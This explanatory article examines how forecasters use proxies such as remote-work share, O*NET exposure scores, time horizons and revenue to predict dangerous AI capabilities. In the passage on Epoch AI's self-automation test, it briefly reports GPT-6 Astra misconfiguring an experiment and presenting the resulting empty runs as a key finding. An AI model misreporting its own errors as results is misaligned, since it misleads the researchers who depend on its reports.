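# Proxies for what AI can do, and how the choice of proxy shapes safety forecasts

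## What a capability proxy is and what it is asked to predict

A capability proxy is a measurable quantity that forecasters use as a substitute for the full range of things AI systems can do, which they cannot measure. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers use these proxies to estimate how soon AI will have abilities that could cause serious harm. Their estimates can differ considerably depending on which proxy they use.

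Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an AI system will be able to shut down a regional power grid without human help. She cannot test this on a live grid, and the systems she worries about most do not exist yet. She could learn something about today's models from a simulated control room, but not when a future system will have this ability. So she looks for something she can measure now, with a record that goes back a few years, and hopes that it changes along with the ability she fears.

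She wants to know the *capability reach* of AI, which is the set of tasks that AI systems can perform at a given date, under stated conditions of cost, tools and reliability. The conditions matter because a system that succeeds in one attempt out of twenty is useless as an autopilot but may be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Her *target* is the quantity she is trying to forecast, here the date on which the attack on the grid comes within AI's capability reach. A *proxy* is something measurable that she uses in place of the target. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability into actual use across people, firms and developers.

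A forecast can have any of three targets, which are easily confused: what AI can do, what people use it for, or what harm follows. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, lists the evidence people use to judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk: incidents, insurance premiums, counts of published software flaws, tests of models' hacking skills, and testimonials. The tests are evidence of capability, and testimonials are mostly evidence of use. Incidents and premiums are evidence of harm, but they also depend on how many people want to attack and how quickly defenders repair their systems. A rise in one of these is weak evidence of a rise in the others.

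Economists who study jobs have the same difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed methods for predicting automation and found that many rate whether AI could do a task in principle but leave out costs, incentives, regulation and the reorganising of work around the new tool. Such ratings can differ greatly from what employers actually automate.

### Four proxies in common use

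The remote-work share is the fraction of jobs, or of working time, that people could do entirely from a computer. Forecasters treat it as an upper bound on how much work an AI system without a body could take over, since such a system presumably couldn't do the rest.

An exposure score estimates how much an occupation's tasks or abilities overlap with what AI can do. People or language models rate individual tasks or abilities, and researchers combine the ratings into one score for the occupation.

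A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, adds new measurements to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers over a hundred software tasks.

Annualised revenue is an AI company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for instance one month's revenue times twelve. Customers seldom keep paying for a system that does nothing for them, so annualised revenue gives a rough lower bound on how much useful work AI does.

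| Proxy | Unit | Producer | Updates | Role in forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-work share | Percentage of jobs or working time | Mostly academic economists | Irregular, study by study | Upper bound on reach |
| Exposure score | Rating per task or occupation | Economists and AI researchers | Irregular; quarterly for the O*NET data beneath many scores | Loose upper bound on near-term use |
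| Time horizon | Minutes or hours of skilled human work | METR | Periodic, with new measurements | Trend |
| Annualised revenue | Dollars per year | AI companies and the press | Irregular; quarterly from listed companies | Lower bound on use, and trend |

None of these bounds is strict. The remote-work share stops being an upper bound once robots are good enough at physical work, and revenue is a poor lower bound where investors subsidise demand.

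### The occupational database behind the scores

Exposure scores and many estimates of remote work rely on one source, the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a free database of US occupations that the Department of Labor sponsors. O*NET collects detailed data on 923 of its 1,016 occupational titles. Each of those 923 occupations has a list of task statements, which are short descriptions of one piece of the work. O*NET links the tasks to about 2,000 "detailed work activities", such as recording shipping information, and groups those into 325 intermediate activities and then 41 general ones. Researchers can therefore rate AI against work at whichever level of detail suits their study.

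O*NET release 31.0, from August 2026, contains 18,838 task statements, along with ratings of how important, relevant and frequent each task is and of the abilities each occupation requires. The U.S. Department of Labor says the data come from continuing surveys of workers, with occupation experts answering instead for some jobs. New versions come out quarterly, but each updates only part of the data. According to O*NET's *What's New?*, the August release added new data from workers and experts for 208 of the 912 occupations that have such data. At that pace a full round takes more than four years, so an exposure score computed today may describe a job as people did it in 2022. The database also does not yet have an item for remote work. A September 2026 technical report adds one and expands the section on working conditions from 57 elements to 81.

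Nearly everyone in the field uses these data anyway. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in _Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System_, reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 drew on the database, so any flaw in it affects most of the literature. (Phil Lewis works at the centre that develops the database.) Their main complaint is that the studies focus too narrowly on tasks. Doing a job well also takes behaviour that no task list covers, and they expect AI to affect this behaviour less, so studies that add up tasks may overstate how much of a job AI can do. They also doubt the raters, who often know either the job or what AI can do, but not both. Averaging many people's ratings removes individual quirks but not the errors that come from ignorance they share.

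Another problem for forecasters of dangerous capabilities is that the database covers only lawful work. It has entries for microbiologists and for penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, but none for people who attack power grids. Forecasters have to guess at the dangerous tasks from similar lawful ones.

### Tests of a good proxy

Five questions help evaluate any proxy. Does it measure what it is supposed to measure? Does it predict outcomes it wasn't fitted to? Does it change before or after its target does? Can interested parties game it? Can it be used to forecast a date?

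One way to check what a proxy measures is to see whether rival versions agree. Epoch AI compared several AI exposure scores occupation by occupation. In the pair that agreed best, one score explained 8% of the variation in the other, and the remaining AI-focused scores were uncorrelated. The scores may capture different components of exposure, as some economists have suggested, in which case a forecast that cites "exposure" is hard to interpret unless it names the score.

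A proxy's successful predictions are stronger evidence when the proxy predates the systems it is tested on. The task ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 match the case studies of AI in customer support, translation, programming and consulting very well, but they were built around GPT-style systems, and most of the case studies were of similar systems. Epoch AI found it more surprising that the scores by Felten and colleagues and by Webb, whose methods predate the recent advances in language models, also matched.

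Revenue arrives after a company has built a capability, turned it into a product and found buyers. Lewis grants that such economic indicators may be of little use for early warning. A new model can be tested before most users have tried it.

A company can game a proxy without cheating. Lewis imagines a company with an unreleased model far better than anything on the market. It can release the model all at once, or release a hundred small upgrades leading up to it over the same months. On a chart that counts how many times a new model has taken the top rank, the second policy looks like an unprecedented burst of progress, though the final model is the same.

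Among the methods Epoch AI reviewed, only expert surveys gave dates; the others indicate which jobs are more open to automation, but not when they would be automated. To get a date from a trend, someone must first choose the level at which the danger begins. Lewis thinks forecasters face too little scrutiny at this step. They extrapolate hours or computing power with some care, but their whole conclusion depends on the claim that a certain number of hours amounts to a transformation, and that claim isn't tested until the trend reaches that number.

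### The problem of units

A proxy that does fairly well on all five questions could still mislead anyone who asks *how much* better one model is than another. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units. An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as first, second and third. An interval scale has equal steps, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as one from 20 to 30. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful. Claims that AI progress is "accelerating" or "hitting a wall" need at least an interval scale, and Lewis holds that the available measures support only an order, or little more.

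Progress can look steady, slowing or speeding up on the same test, depending on the measure. Suppose three models, released a year apart, take a test of 100 tasks. Model A solves 20, model B 40 and model C 60. The longest tasks they can complete take a skilled person 15 minutes, one hour and four hours, respectively. Progress is steady if measured by the number of tasks solved, which rises by 20 each year. It is slowing if measured by the percentage increase in that number, which falls from 100% to 50%. It is speeding up if measured by the length of the longest task in human working time, which rises by 45 minutes in the first year and three hours in the second.

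Statistical machinery does not remove the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, rests on this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With α set to 1, a model that climbs from 27% to 50% has gained one unit of capability, and one that climbs from 50% to 88% has gained two. Those sizes depend on the S-curve. A straight line with its ends cut off fits the benchmark data about equally well but would space the models differently. Lewis concedes that swapping the curves changes the overall picture rather little. The more serious worry is that the equation assumes a curve of the same basic shape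 for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

Lewis doubts that an AI model's capability is proportional to its time horizon, even though hours have a true zero. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post by Lizka Vaintrob on which Lewis builds, is less concerned and counts time horizons among the few measures with natural units. Lewis points to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single version upgrade would have added more capability than the entire history of AI before it. Lewis thinks the likely explanation is that the people whose times set the scale need exponentially more time as a task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability show up as exponential gains in hours.

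The example is a little unfair, as Lewis admits. At an 80% success rate, the same upgrade was only about 40% as large as all earlier gains combined, and the error bars are wide at that end of the scale. Another objection is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that handles tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much. That seems a reasonable defence of hours as a unit of work, but it is a weaker defence of hours as a unit of ability.

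The argument also affects whether two proxies can confirm each other. Both the ECI and the time horizon show progress speeding up in 2024, but Lewis suggests that the same measurement artefact may explain both. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and METR's task set shifts from very short tasks to longer, multi-step ones roughly where its trend steepens. Lewis rightly calls this case far from conclusive, since reasoning models also arrived in 2024 and a real acceleration would produce much the same results.

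A commenter on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with the post's main point. Lewis regards money as the least bad summary because it measures what a system is worth to someone rather than its ability. Money has proper units, but that does not make a revenue curve safe to extend. The same commenter noted that Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years if the trend held.

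Within limits, models keep their ranking when the way of counting changes. In the invented example, all three ways put C above B and B above A, but real rankings are less clear. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the error on a horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The ranking can also depend on how hard the problems are. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Vaintrob found what looked like a case of one model solving about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest, while another solved 60% and 5%, so it is not obvious which is better at mathematics.

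The forecaster can also still forecast the measure itself. The horizon in the invented example quadrupled each year, so she can predict 16 hours for next year's model. A straight line through the hours would give seven instead, and next year's test will show which prediction is right. Relabelling the axis does not change the date, because if 16 hours corresponds to 80 tasks solved, the model reaches both on the same day. She still needs to find the threshold. To learn whether 16 hours is enough for the attack on the grid, she needs evidence about such attacks, such as how long a skilled team takes on each stage and which stages current models fail.

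## Work that can be done remotely

Remote workers receive and send all their work through a computer. An AI system with a computer and a network connection has the same inputs and outputs, so a capable enough system could in principle do the same work. Physical work would also require robots, which have improved more slowly than software. Epoch AI therefore argues that AI might automate a large share of knowledge work before it overtakes people in physical jobs. For the same reason, forecasters use the share of work that can be done remotely as a ceiling on what AI could automate without robots.

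A forecaster can calculate this ceiling from data about existing jobs, without testing any AI. This is convenient, but it also means that the ceiling does not depend on what AI can currently do.

### Two ways of counting

The best-known count comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), in which the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated how much of the US workforce could keep working through the pandemic. O*NET had no question about working from home, so they looked for survey answers that would make it impossible. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, its average worker used email less than once a month or dealt with violent people at least once a week, or if most of its workers were outdoors every day. Of the nearly 1,000 occupations they classified, those that could be done at home accounted for 37% of US jobs and about 46% of wages, so these jobs paid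 about 45% more on average than the others. When Dingel and Neiman applied the classification to other countries, the results correlated well with how many people there reported working from home.

Epoch AI later had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label each task statement in O*NET as remote or not, and then checked a small random sample by hand. GPT-4o labeled about 34% of tasks as remote. But only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and only 18% had all of their top three.

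Epoch AI was surprised that its count came to 13% when the 2020 count was 37%. It attributes the gap to the counts' different purposes. The 2020 count included jobs that people could keep going from home in an emergency. Patients that year accepted video calls with doctors, for example, because they might otherwise have had no appointment. Epoch AI was looking for tasks that an AI with control of a computer might soon take over, so it had no reason to relax the usual standard.

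An occupation passed Dingel and Neiman's test unless some answer ruled it out, but it passed Epoch AI's test only if every one of its top tasks qualified. A single top task that needed a person on site was therefore enough to fail Epoch AI's test, even if the worker spent most of the week at a screen.

Remote tasks cluster in certain jobs. If they were scattered at random, fewer than one occupation in 200 would have five out of five (0.34⁵ is about 0.0045), but 13% do. Assuming that occupations have similar numbers of tasks, these fully remote occupations can contain only a bit more than a third of the remote tasks. The rest belong to jobs that also require someone to do something important in person. An AI that could do every remote task would therefore change many jobs but replace relatively few outright.

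### From a share of tasks to the size of the economy

To estimate what full automation of remote work would do to output, Epoch AI used a standard formula from macroeconomics:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of non-remote work, α is the weight of remote work, and A is general productivity. The parameter ρ sets how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is below 1, the two kinds of work are complements, and a sector that becomes very productive shrinks as a share of the economy, as farming did. It is now 1–2% of US output. If σ is above 1, the productive sector grows as a share of the economy, as textiles did in industrial Britain.

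Epoch AI models automation in the formula as a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in R, which would require tens of billions of digital workers in data centres. It assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move into non-remote jobs.

A simplified version shows where the results come from. It sets A, R and N to 1 for today's economy and α to 0.34, so output is also 1. If remote workers are 34% of the workforce and half of them move to non-remote jobs, non-remote workers rise from 66% to 83% of the original workforce, and N rises to about 1.26.

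With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N). As R grows, 0.34/R shrinks towards zero and output approaches N/0.66, which is about 1.9. Adding more digital workers cannot raise output above this limit, because there are too few people doing the in-person work. If nobody changed jobs, the limit would be about 1.5, so more than two-fifths of the gain comes from people changing jobs.

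With σ at 10, ρ is 0.9. A hundredfold increase in R makes the remote term about 21 (0.34 × 100^0.9), while the non-remote term stays below 1. Raising the sum to the power 1/0.9 gives about 31. Output can grow this much because remote work can replace almost all other work. Epoch AI describes the two cases as a doubling and a more than tenfold increase in output. Over a decade, those would mean annual growth of over 7% and over 25%.

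| σ | ρ | Output with 100 times the remote work (today = 1) | Output with 1,000 times the remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 17 | 130 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 26 | 240 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 31 | 300 |

At a hundredfold increase, it hardly matters whether σ is 4 or 10. It matters enormously whether σ is above or below 1.

Epoch AI thinks σ is well above 1 and that the tenfold case is more likely. Roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working. Epoch AI also uses skilled and unskilled labour as a stand-in for remote and non-remote work. A review of 682 estimates of σ for that pair found that most were between 1 and 3, and that the true value may be nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias. The 0.5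 comes from studies of food and other goods, which Epoch AI chose as the most pessimistic comparison it could think of.

The pandemic evidence seems to be a weak basis for estimating σ. An accountant who starts working from home is still doing accounting, so her move shows that her job could always be done remotely, but it is little evidence that extra accounting could replace nursing. Epoch AI acknowledges this reading and replies that it makes no difference, because a larger remote share would also make the effect of automation very large. But the reading does change the size of the effect. If half of all work is remote and σ is 0.5, the limit in the simplified version rises from 1.9 to 3, still far from tenfold.

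Epoch AI also treats the 34% as a share of work, although it is a share of task statements and some tasks take up far more time and pay than others. The formula assumes that σ stays the same while remote work grows a hundredfold, which is far outside the range of any data. Epoch AI points out that other assumptions are conservative, since the formula leaves out any speed-up in research from the additional digital workers.

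The exercise is of limited use for predicting when a dangerous capability will arrive, because it starts on the day AI can already do all remote work and doesn't estimate when that day will come.

### What AI agents can finish

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tried to measure how close AI is to that point by giving real freelance commissions to AI agents, which are models that can operate a computer over many steps. According to Epoch AI's summary page, also titled *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, with over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. That averages about 25 hours and $580 per project. The fields include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis.

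Human evaluators compare the agent's files with those a paid professional produced for the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, by the standard of what a paying client would accept. Unfinished work, such as a nearly complete floor plan, gets no partial credit.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six of 240. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Another published figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, probably excludes four projects the model did not finish, since 38 is 16.1% of 236. Both companies have released newer models since, so the current rate may well be higher.

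The failures are often close enough to look like successes. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. In another project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom. It delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a malformed block.

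Part of the rise since October 2025 comes from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety now runs each model in the coding agent made by that model's developer, with an added tool for clicking and typing in ordinary programs. The agent has a Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics chip if needed. A second agent acts as a demanding client and sends work back until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. The Center found that this improves results, but it has not published scores for the old models in the new set-up, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from better models.

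The spending cap also differed, at $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token and would otherwise have hit the cap too often. Even $150 is about a quarter of the average project's value. But a client who couldn't tell in advance which projects would succeed would need about six attempts for each acceptable result, which would cost about $950 at the $150 cap, plus the time to check them.

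Checking is expensive, so the Center also built an AI grader, an agent that opens both sets of files in the proper applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The developers tuned it until it matched the human pass rate of 3.3% on four earlier models. On two newer models, it passed far too much work. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while humans passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while humans passed 8.3%. The Center attributes this to the grader needing the same computer skills as the worker. To catch the fake bathroom, it would have had to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry, which current agents do unreliably.

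The AI grader still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a forecaster could trust it on which model is better, but not on when AI will pass 15%. This is a practical example of the problem with units. The grader's scores already put GPT-5.5 past 15%, but by human grading only Fable 5 had reached that level.

The benchmark's projects are self-contained, with a written brief and files to hand over, and they lean towards design and media, whereas much remote work consists of meetings, shared documents and decisions that depend on what happened last month. Multiplying 15.8% by the 34% of tasks that are remote therefore doesn't show that AI can do 5% of all work. Forecasters also can't assume that AI will learn to do the short projects first, since length did not predict failure on this benchmark.

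### A research group tests its own jobs

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on this messier kind of work, using tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but all of their work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

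The mistakes explain how both can be true. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A human researcher could use the rest of the work, but only after finding the error. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style and still produced a chart too crowded to read.

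A pass rate can stay near zero for a long time while the work improves, and then climb quickly. Consider a hypothetical task with 20 criteria, all of which the work must meet. If a model meets each criterion independently 65% of the time, it passes the task about one time in 5,500. At 95% per criterion it passes 36% of the time, and at 99% it passes 82%. Real errors are not independent, so the true curve is gentler, but extending early pass rates in a straight line could still give a date for automation that is much too late.

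Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do. But it makes the 65% a poor measure of how much of the job is left, because AI will keep failing a test that drops its solved tasks, however much work it takes over.

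### What happened on freelance platforms

Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelance work, shows how clients use these capabilities. Almost all the work on it is remote, so the remote-work share would be about the same for every category.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork workers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They used the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues to estimate each job category's exposure, meaning how much of its work a language model could speed up, and compared the categories before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Contracts in the most exposed category, translation, fell by about 7.0% relative to an unexposed one such as audio and music production. In the last four quarters the gap was 9.6%. The true gap may be larger, because the sample leaves out people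 who closed their accounts before March 2026.

In exposed categories, a worker's education, experience and ratings also became less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Part of the first change occurred simply because demand fell, since the method splits predicted demand into four parts. The growing weight of price is harder to explain that way. Siddiq and Zhang think clients expect AI to even out the quality of the work, and so see less reason to pay for a better freelancer.

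These effects began when AI could finish almost no commissions to a professional standard. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million job listings on a large platform. After ChatGPT's launch, postings for easily automated work fell by 21% relative to postings for manual-intensive work. The data ended in July 2023, more than two years before the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

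The most likely reason is that clients don't need a complete replacement. Someone who would have paid $50 for a translation may accept a rougher one from a chatbot for free. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, but the whole market fell by 19.1%, so AI may not have caused the entire drop.

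Meanwhile, AI is creating projects that earlier counts of remote work could not have included. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed-price budgets for these projects were about 52% higher than for other postings in the same line of work, and hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. These are associations, and OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from the idea that AI brings freelancers bigger jobs. Still, if clients keep creating new remote work for people to do with AI, AI could take over most of the tasks on the 2020 list while people's share of remote work falls much less.

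### Is remote work really an upper bound?

Driverless taxis are a counterexample to treating remote work as a ceiling on what AI can do. Nobody can drive a conventional taxi from home, so a count of remote work excludes the job, yet AI now does it in some cities. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) quotes a warning from Uber that robotaxis could mean less work for many drivers in the long run. A defender could answer that the ceiling applied only to AI without a body, and that a car is a body, but a forecaster who wants to know everything AI can do still has to include driverless taxis.

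AI can also help with physical work by instructing a person on site. A novice with a phone can show a model a broken boiler and follow its instructions one step at a time. The novice still has to do the physical work and may be clumsy, but the model remotely supplies the knowledge that made it a skilled job. How much a novice can do with such guidance is an empirical question that matters a good deal for laboratory work in biology.

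A third difficulty is that the classification records how employers organise work. Power grid operators may sit in a control room for security and reliability, so their job can count as on-site. But they work on computers, and an attacker who can reach those computers from outside can work remotely even if O*NET's survey answers suggest that the operators can't. For a forecast about cyberattacks, it is more useful to know which machines are connected to a network.

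Epoch AI argued that automation of knowledge work would probably advance faster than robotics, and it allowed for later progress in robotics. In that argument, remote work marks only what comes first. This claim about order also fits company safety thresholds that use a remote researcher as their yardstick, and it can hold despite a few exceptions. Driving is an exception, but it is only one occupation, and companies have spent many years and a great deal of money on automating it.

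But the weaker claim does not justify treating 34% or 37% as a limit on how much work AI will reach by a given year. The evidence on the order in which AI takes on different kinds of work is also mixed so far. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers while the best AI agent still failed about five in six freelance projects that a person could do from home.

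## How occupational exposure scores are built

Exposure scores distinguish between kinds of computer work, such as translating a menu and negotiating a merger, that a count of remote work treats alike. To describe what AI can do, researchers have used expert opinion, patents, benchmarks, ratings generated by language models and logs of real conversations. Nearly all the scores use job descriptions from O*NET, so they differ mostly because of how researchers describe AI and how they add up the results.

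### Expert labels and patents

For *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations, giving each a 1 if they thought it automatable and a 0 if not. They say they based the labels on "eyeballing" O*NET's tasks and job descriptions (quoted in emptywheel's blog post *The Future of Work Part 4*, 2017). They then picked nine O*NET variables, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, to represent three things they considered hard for machines: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Finally, they used a statistical method called a Gaussian process classifier to compare each of 702 occupations with the 70 labelled ones on those variables and estimate the probability that it was automatable. Occupations with a probability above 70% made up about 47% of US employment.

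The probability is the chance that an occupation belongs with those the experts marked 1, not the chance that machines will take over the job by a given year. The experts also judged whole occupations, although machines usually take over only some of a job's tasks. Epoch AI notes that later studies of individual tasks typically found far fewer jobs at high risk. One estimated the share at 9% across OECD countries.

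Michael Webb's score uses the text of patents instead of a panel of experts. According to Epoch AI, Webb extracted verb-noun pairs from AI patents and looked for matches in O*NET's task descriptions. A hypothetical patent on finding faults in turbines would yield the pair "detect fault" and raise the score of any occupation whose tasks include detecting faults. Webb scored exposure to ordinary software and to industrial robots in the same way, using different patents.

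Power plant operators, chemical engineers and optometrists are among the most exposed occupations on this score, and mail carriers and college teachers are among the least. The patents predate generative AI, so the low rank of college teachers doesn't account for students now being able to ask a chatbot for explanations. Newer patents could correct this, but they would still only show what inventors wanted to protect, and some of those inventions may never work.

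### Benchmarks and abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, started from ten AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, for which benchmarks had tracked progress. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, whether each application was related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities. Adding up the answers over the ten applications gives each ability an exposure. The score of an occupation is a weighted average of these:

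score = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

A is the exposure of an ability, L is the level of that ability the occupation requires, and I is how important the ability is to the occupation. Both sums run over all 52 abilities.

In a talk on the method, Seamans (2024) compared surgeons with slaughterers and meat packers, who are in the 2nd percentile of exposure. Both jobs need steady hands and nimble fingers, but surgeons also need abilities such as deductive reasoning, which raise their score. Suppose there were only two abilities, reasoning with an exposure of 6 and dexterity with an exposure of 2. Dexterity has a weight (L × I) of 20 in both jobs, while reasoning has a weight of 20 for the surgeon and 4 for the meat packer. The weighted average is then 4 for the surgeon and about 2.7 for the meat packer.

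The averaging is reasonable for finding jobs in which AI could help, but misleading for finding jobs it could do alone, because an AI that reasons perfectly but has no hands can't remove an appendix. The survey also covered only whether an application and an ability were related, such as translation and reading, so the score would stay the same even if a translation system doubled in quality.

### Halving the time a task takes

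Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks directly. Their raters imagined a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model, which could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing about the past year unless the user supplied it. They gave each task one of these labels:

- **E0:** the model cannot cut the time the task takes by half or more at equal quality.
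- **E1:** the model alone can cut the time by at least half.
- **E2:** the model alone cannot, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that could.

Equal quality means that the person who receives the work would not notice or care that the worker had help. Another label, E3, covers tasks that need image capabilities, but Eloundou and colleagues count it together with E2. Translating a text is E1, and repairing factory equipment is E0. They label negotiating a contract E2 on the grounds that both parties could write down their views and have a language model resolve the dispute. Some E2 labels therefore depend on rather optimistic assumptions about software.

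People and GPT-4 both rated the tasks. They agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was E1, but each used that label for only about 15% of tasks, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time if they had assigned it at random at that rate. The correlation between their E1 ratings was only 0.22, compared with 0.65 for their ratings of whether a task was exposed at all.

Eloundou and colleagues compute three scores for each occupation, counting tasks that O*NET labels core twice as much as supplemental ones. E1 alone is the lower bound, E1 + E2 is the upper bound, and E1 + 0.5·E2 is the figure they mostly use. Based on the human ratings, the average occupation scores 0.14, 0.46 and 0.30 respectively.

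Here is how the rubric might apply to a power grid operator, with six invented tasks and labels:

| Task | Type | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the shift report | Core | 2 | E1 |
| Watch readings for signs of a fault | Core | 2 | E2 |
| Plan how to reroute power | Core | 2 | E2 |
| Direct crews in person during an outage | Core | 2 | E0 |
| Summarise new safety rules | Supplemental | 1 | E1 |
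| Inspect equipment at a substation | Supplemental | 1 | E0 |

The weights add up to 10. The E1 tasks account for 3 of the 10 and the E2 tasks for 4, so the score is 0.3 + 0.4δ, where δ is the credit for an E2 task. With the usual δ of one half, the operator scores 0.5. If a rater decided that no software could speed up rerouting power and changed that task's label to E0, the score would fall to 0.4.

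If the weights match the time each task takes, the E1 tasks fill 30% of the operator's week, and doing them in half the time frees 15% of the week. Even if someone built all the software for the E2 tasks, the guaranteed saving would be only 35%, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that AI halves the operator's working time.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, varied δ for the whole US workforce. The last column of this table uses their figures for the GPT-4 ratings from 2023:

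| δ | Grid operator's score | US workers in occupations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 5.5 million |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 10.5 million |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 36.2 million |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 61.5 million |
| 1 | 0.7 | 74.1 million |

The number of exposed workers rises more than thirteenfold without any change in what AI can do. Mouchel and colleagues argue that δ, the weight given to unbuilt software, is a normative choice that no data can settle. That seems right for deciding how much this software should count today. But a forecaster also wants to know when someone will build it, which is a factual question even if nobody knows the answer yet. A fixed δ gives software that is a month away the same weight as software that is twenty years away.

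### Adding records of use

In 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic added evidence of what people actually do with AI. They matched conversations with the company's model Claude, and requests that other software sends to it, to O*NET tasks. Mouchel and colleagues give the formula for a single task:

task score = [at least 100 work uses] × [2023 rating of at least 0.5] × a

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The factor a lies between 0.5 and 1, and is higher when people hand the task over to Claude than when they work on it with Claude. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the estimated time each takes.

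Because of the second bracket, a task labeled E0 in 2023 scores zero no matter how often people now use Claude for it, so the logs can remove tasks from the 2023 list but not add any. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched score above zero.

Microsoft's score uses conversations with its assistant Copilot. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) describes the score in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (August 2026). It accounts for how often the AI succeeded and requires that the AI helped with at least a moderate part of the activity. Microsoft matches conversations to O*NET's intermediate work activities, which are broader than tasks and can therefore hide important differences. For example, Eloundou and colleagues note that "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier handing over money and an online merchant emailing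 a receipt.

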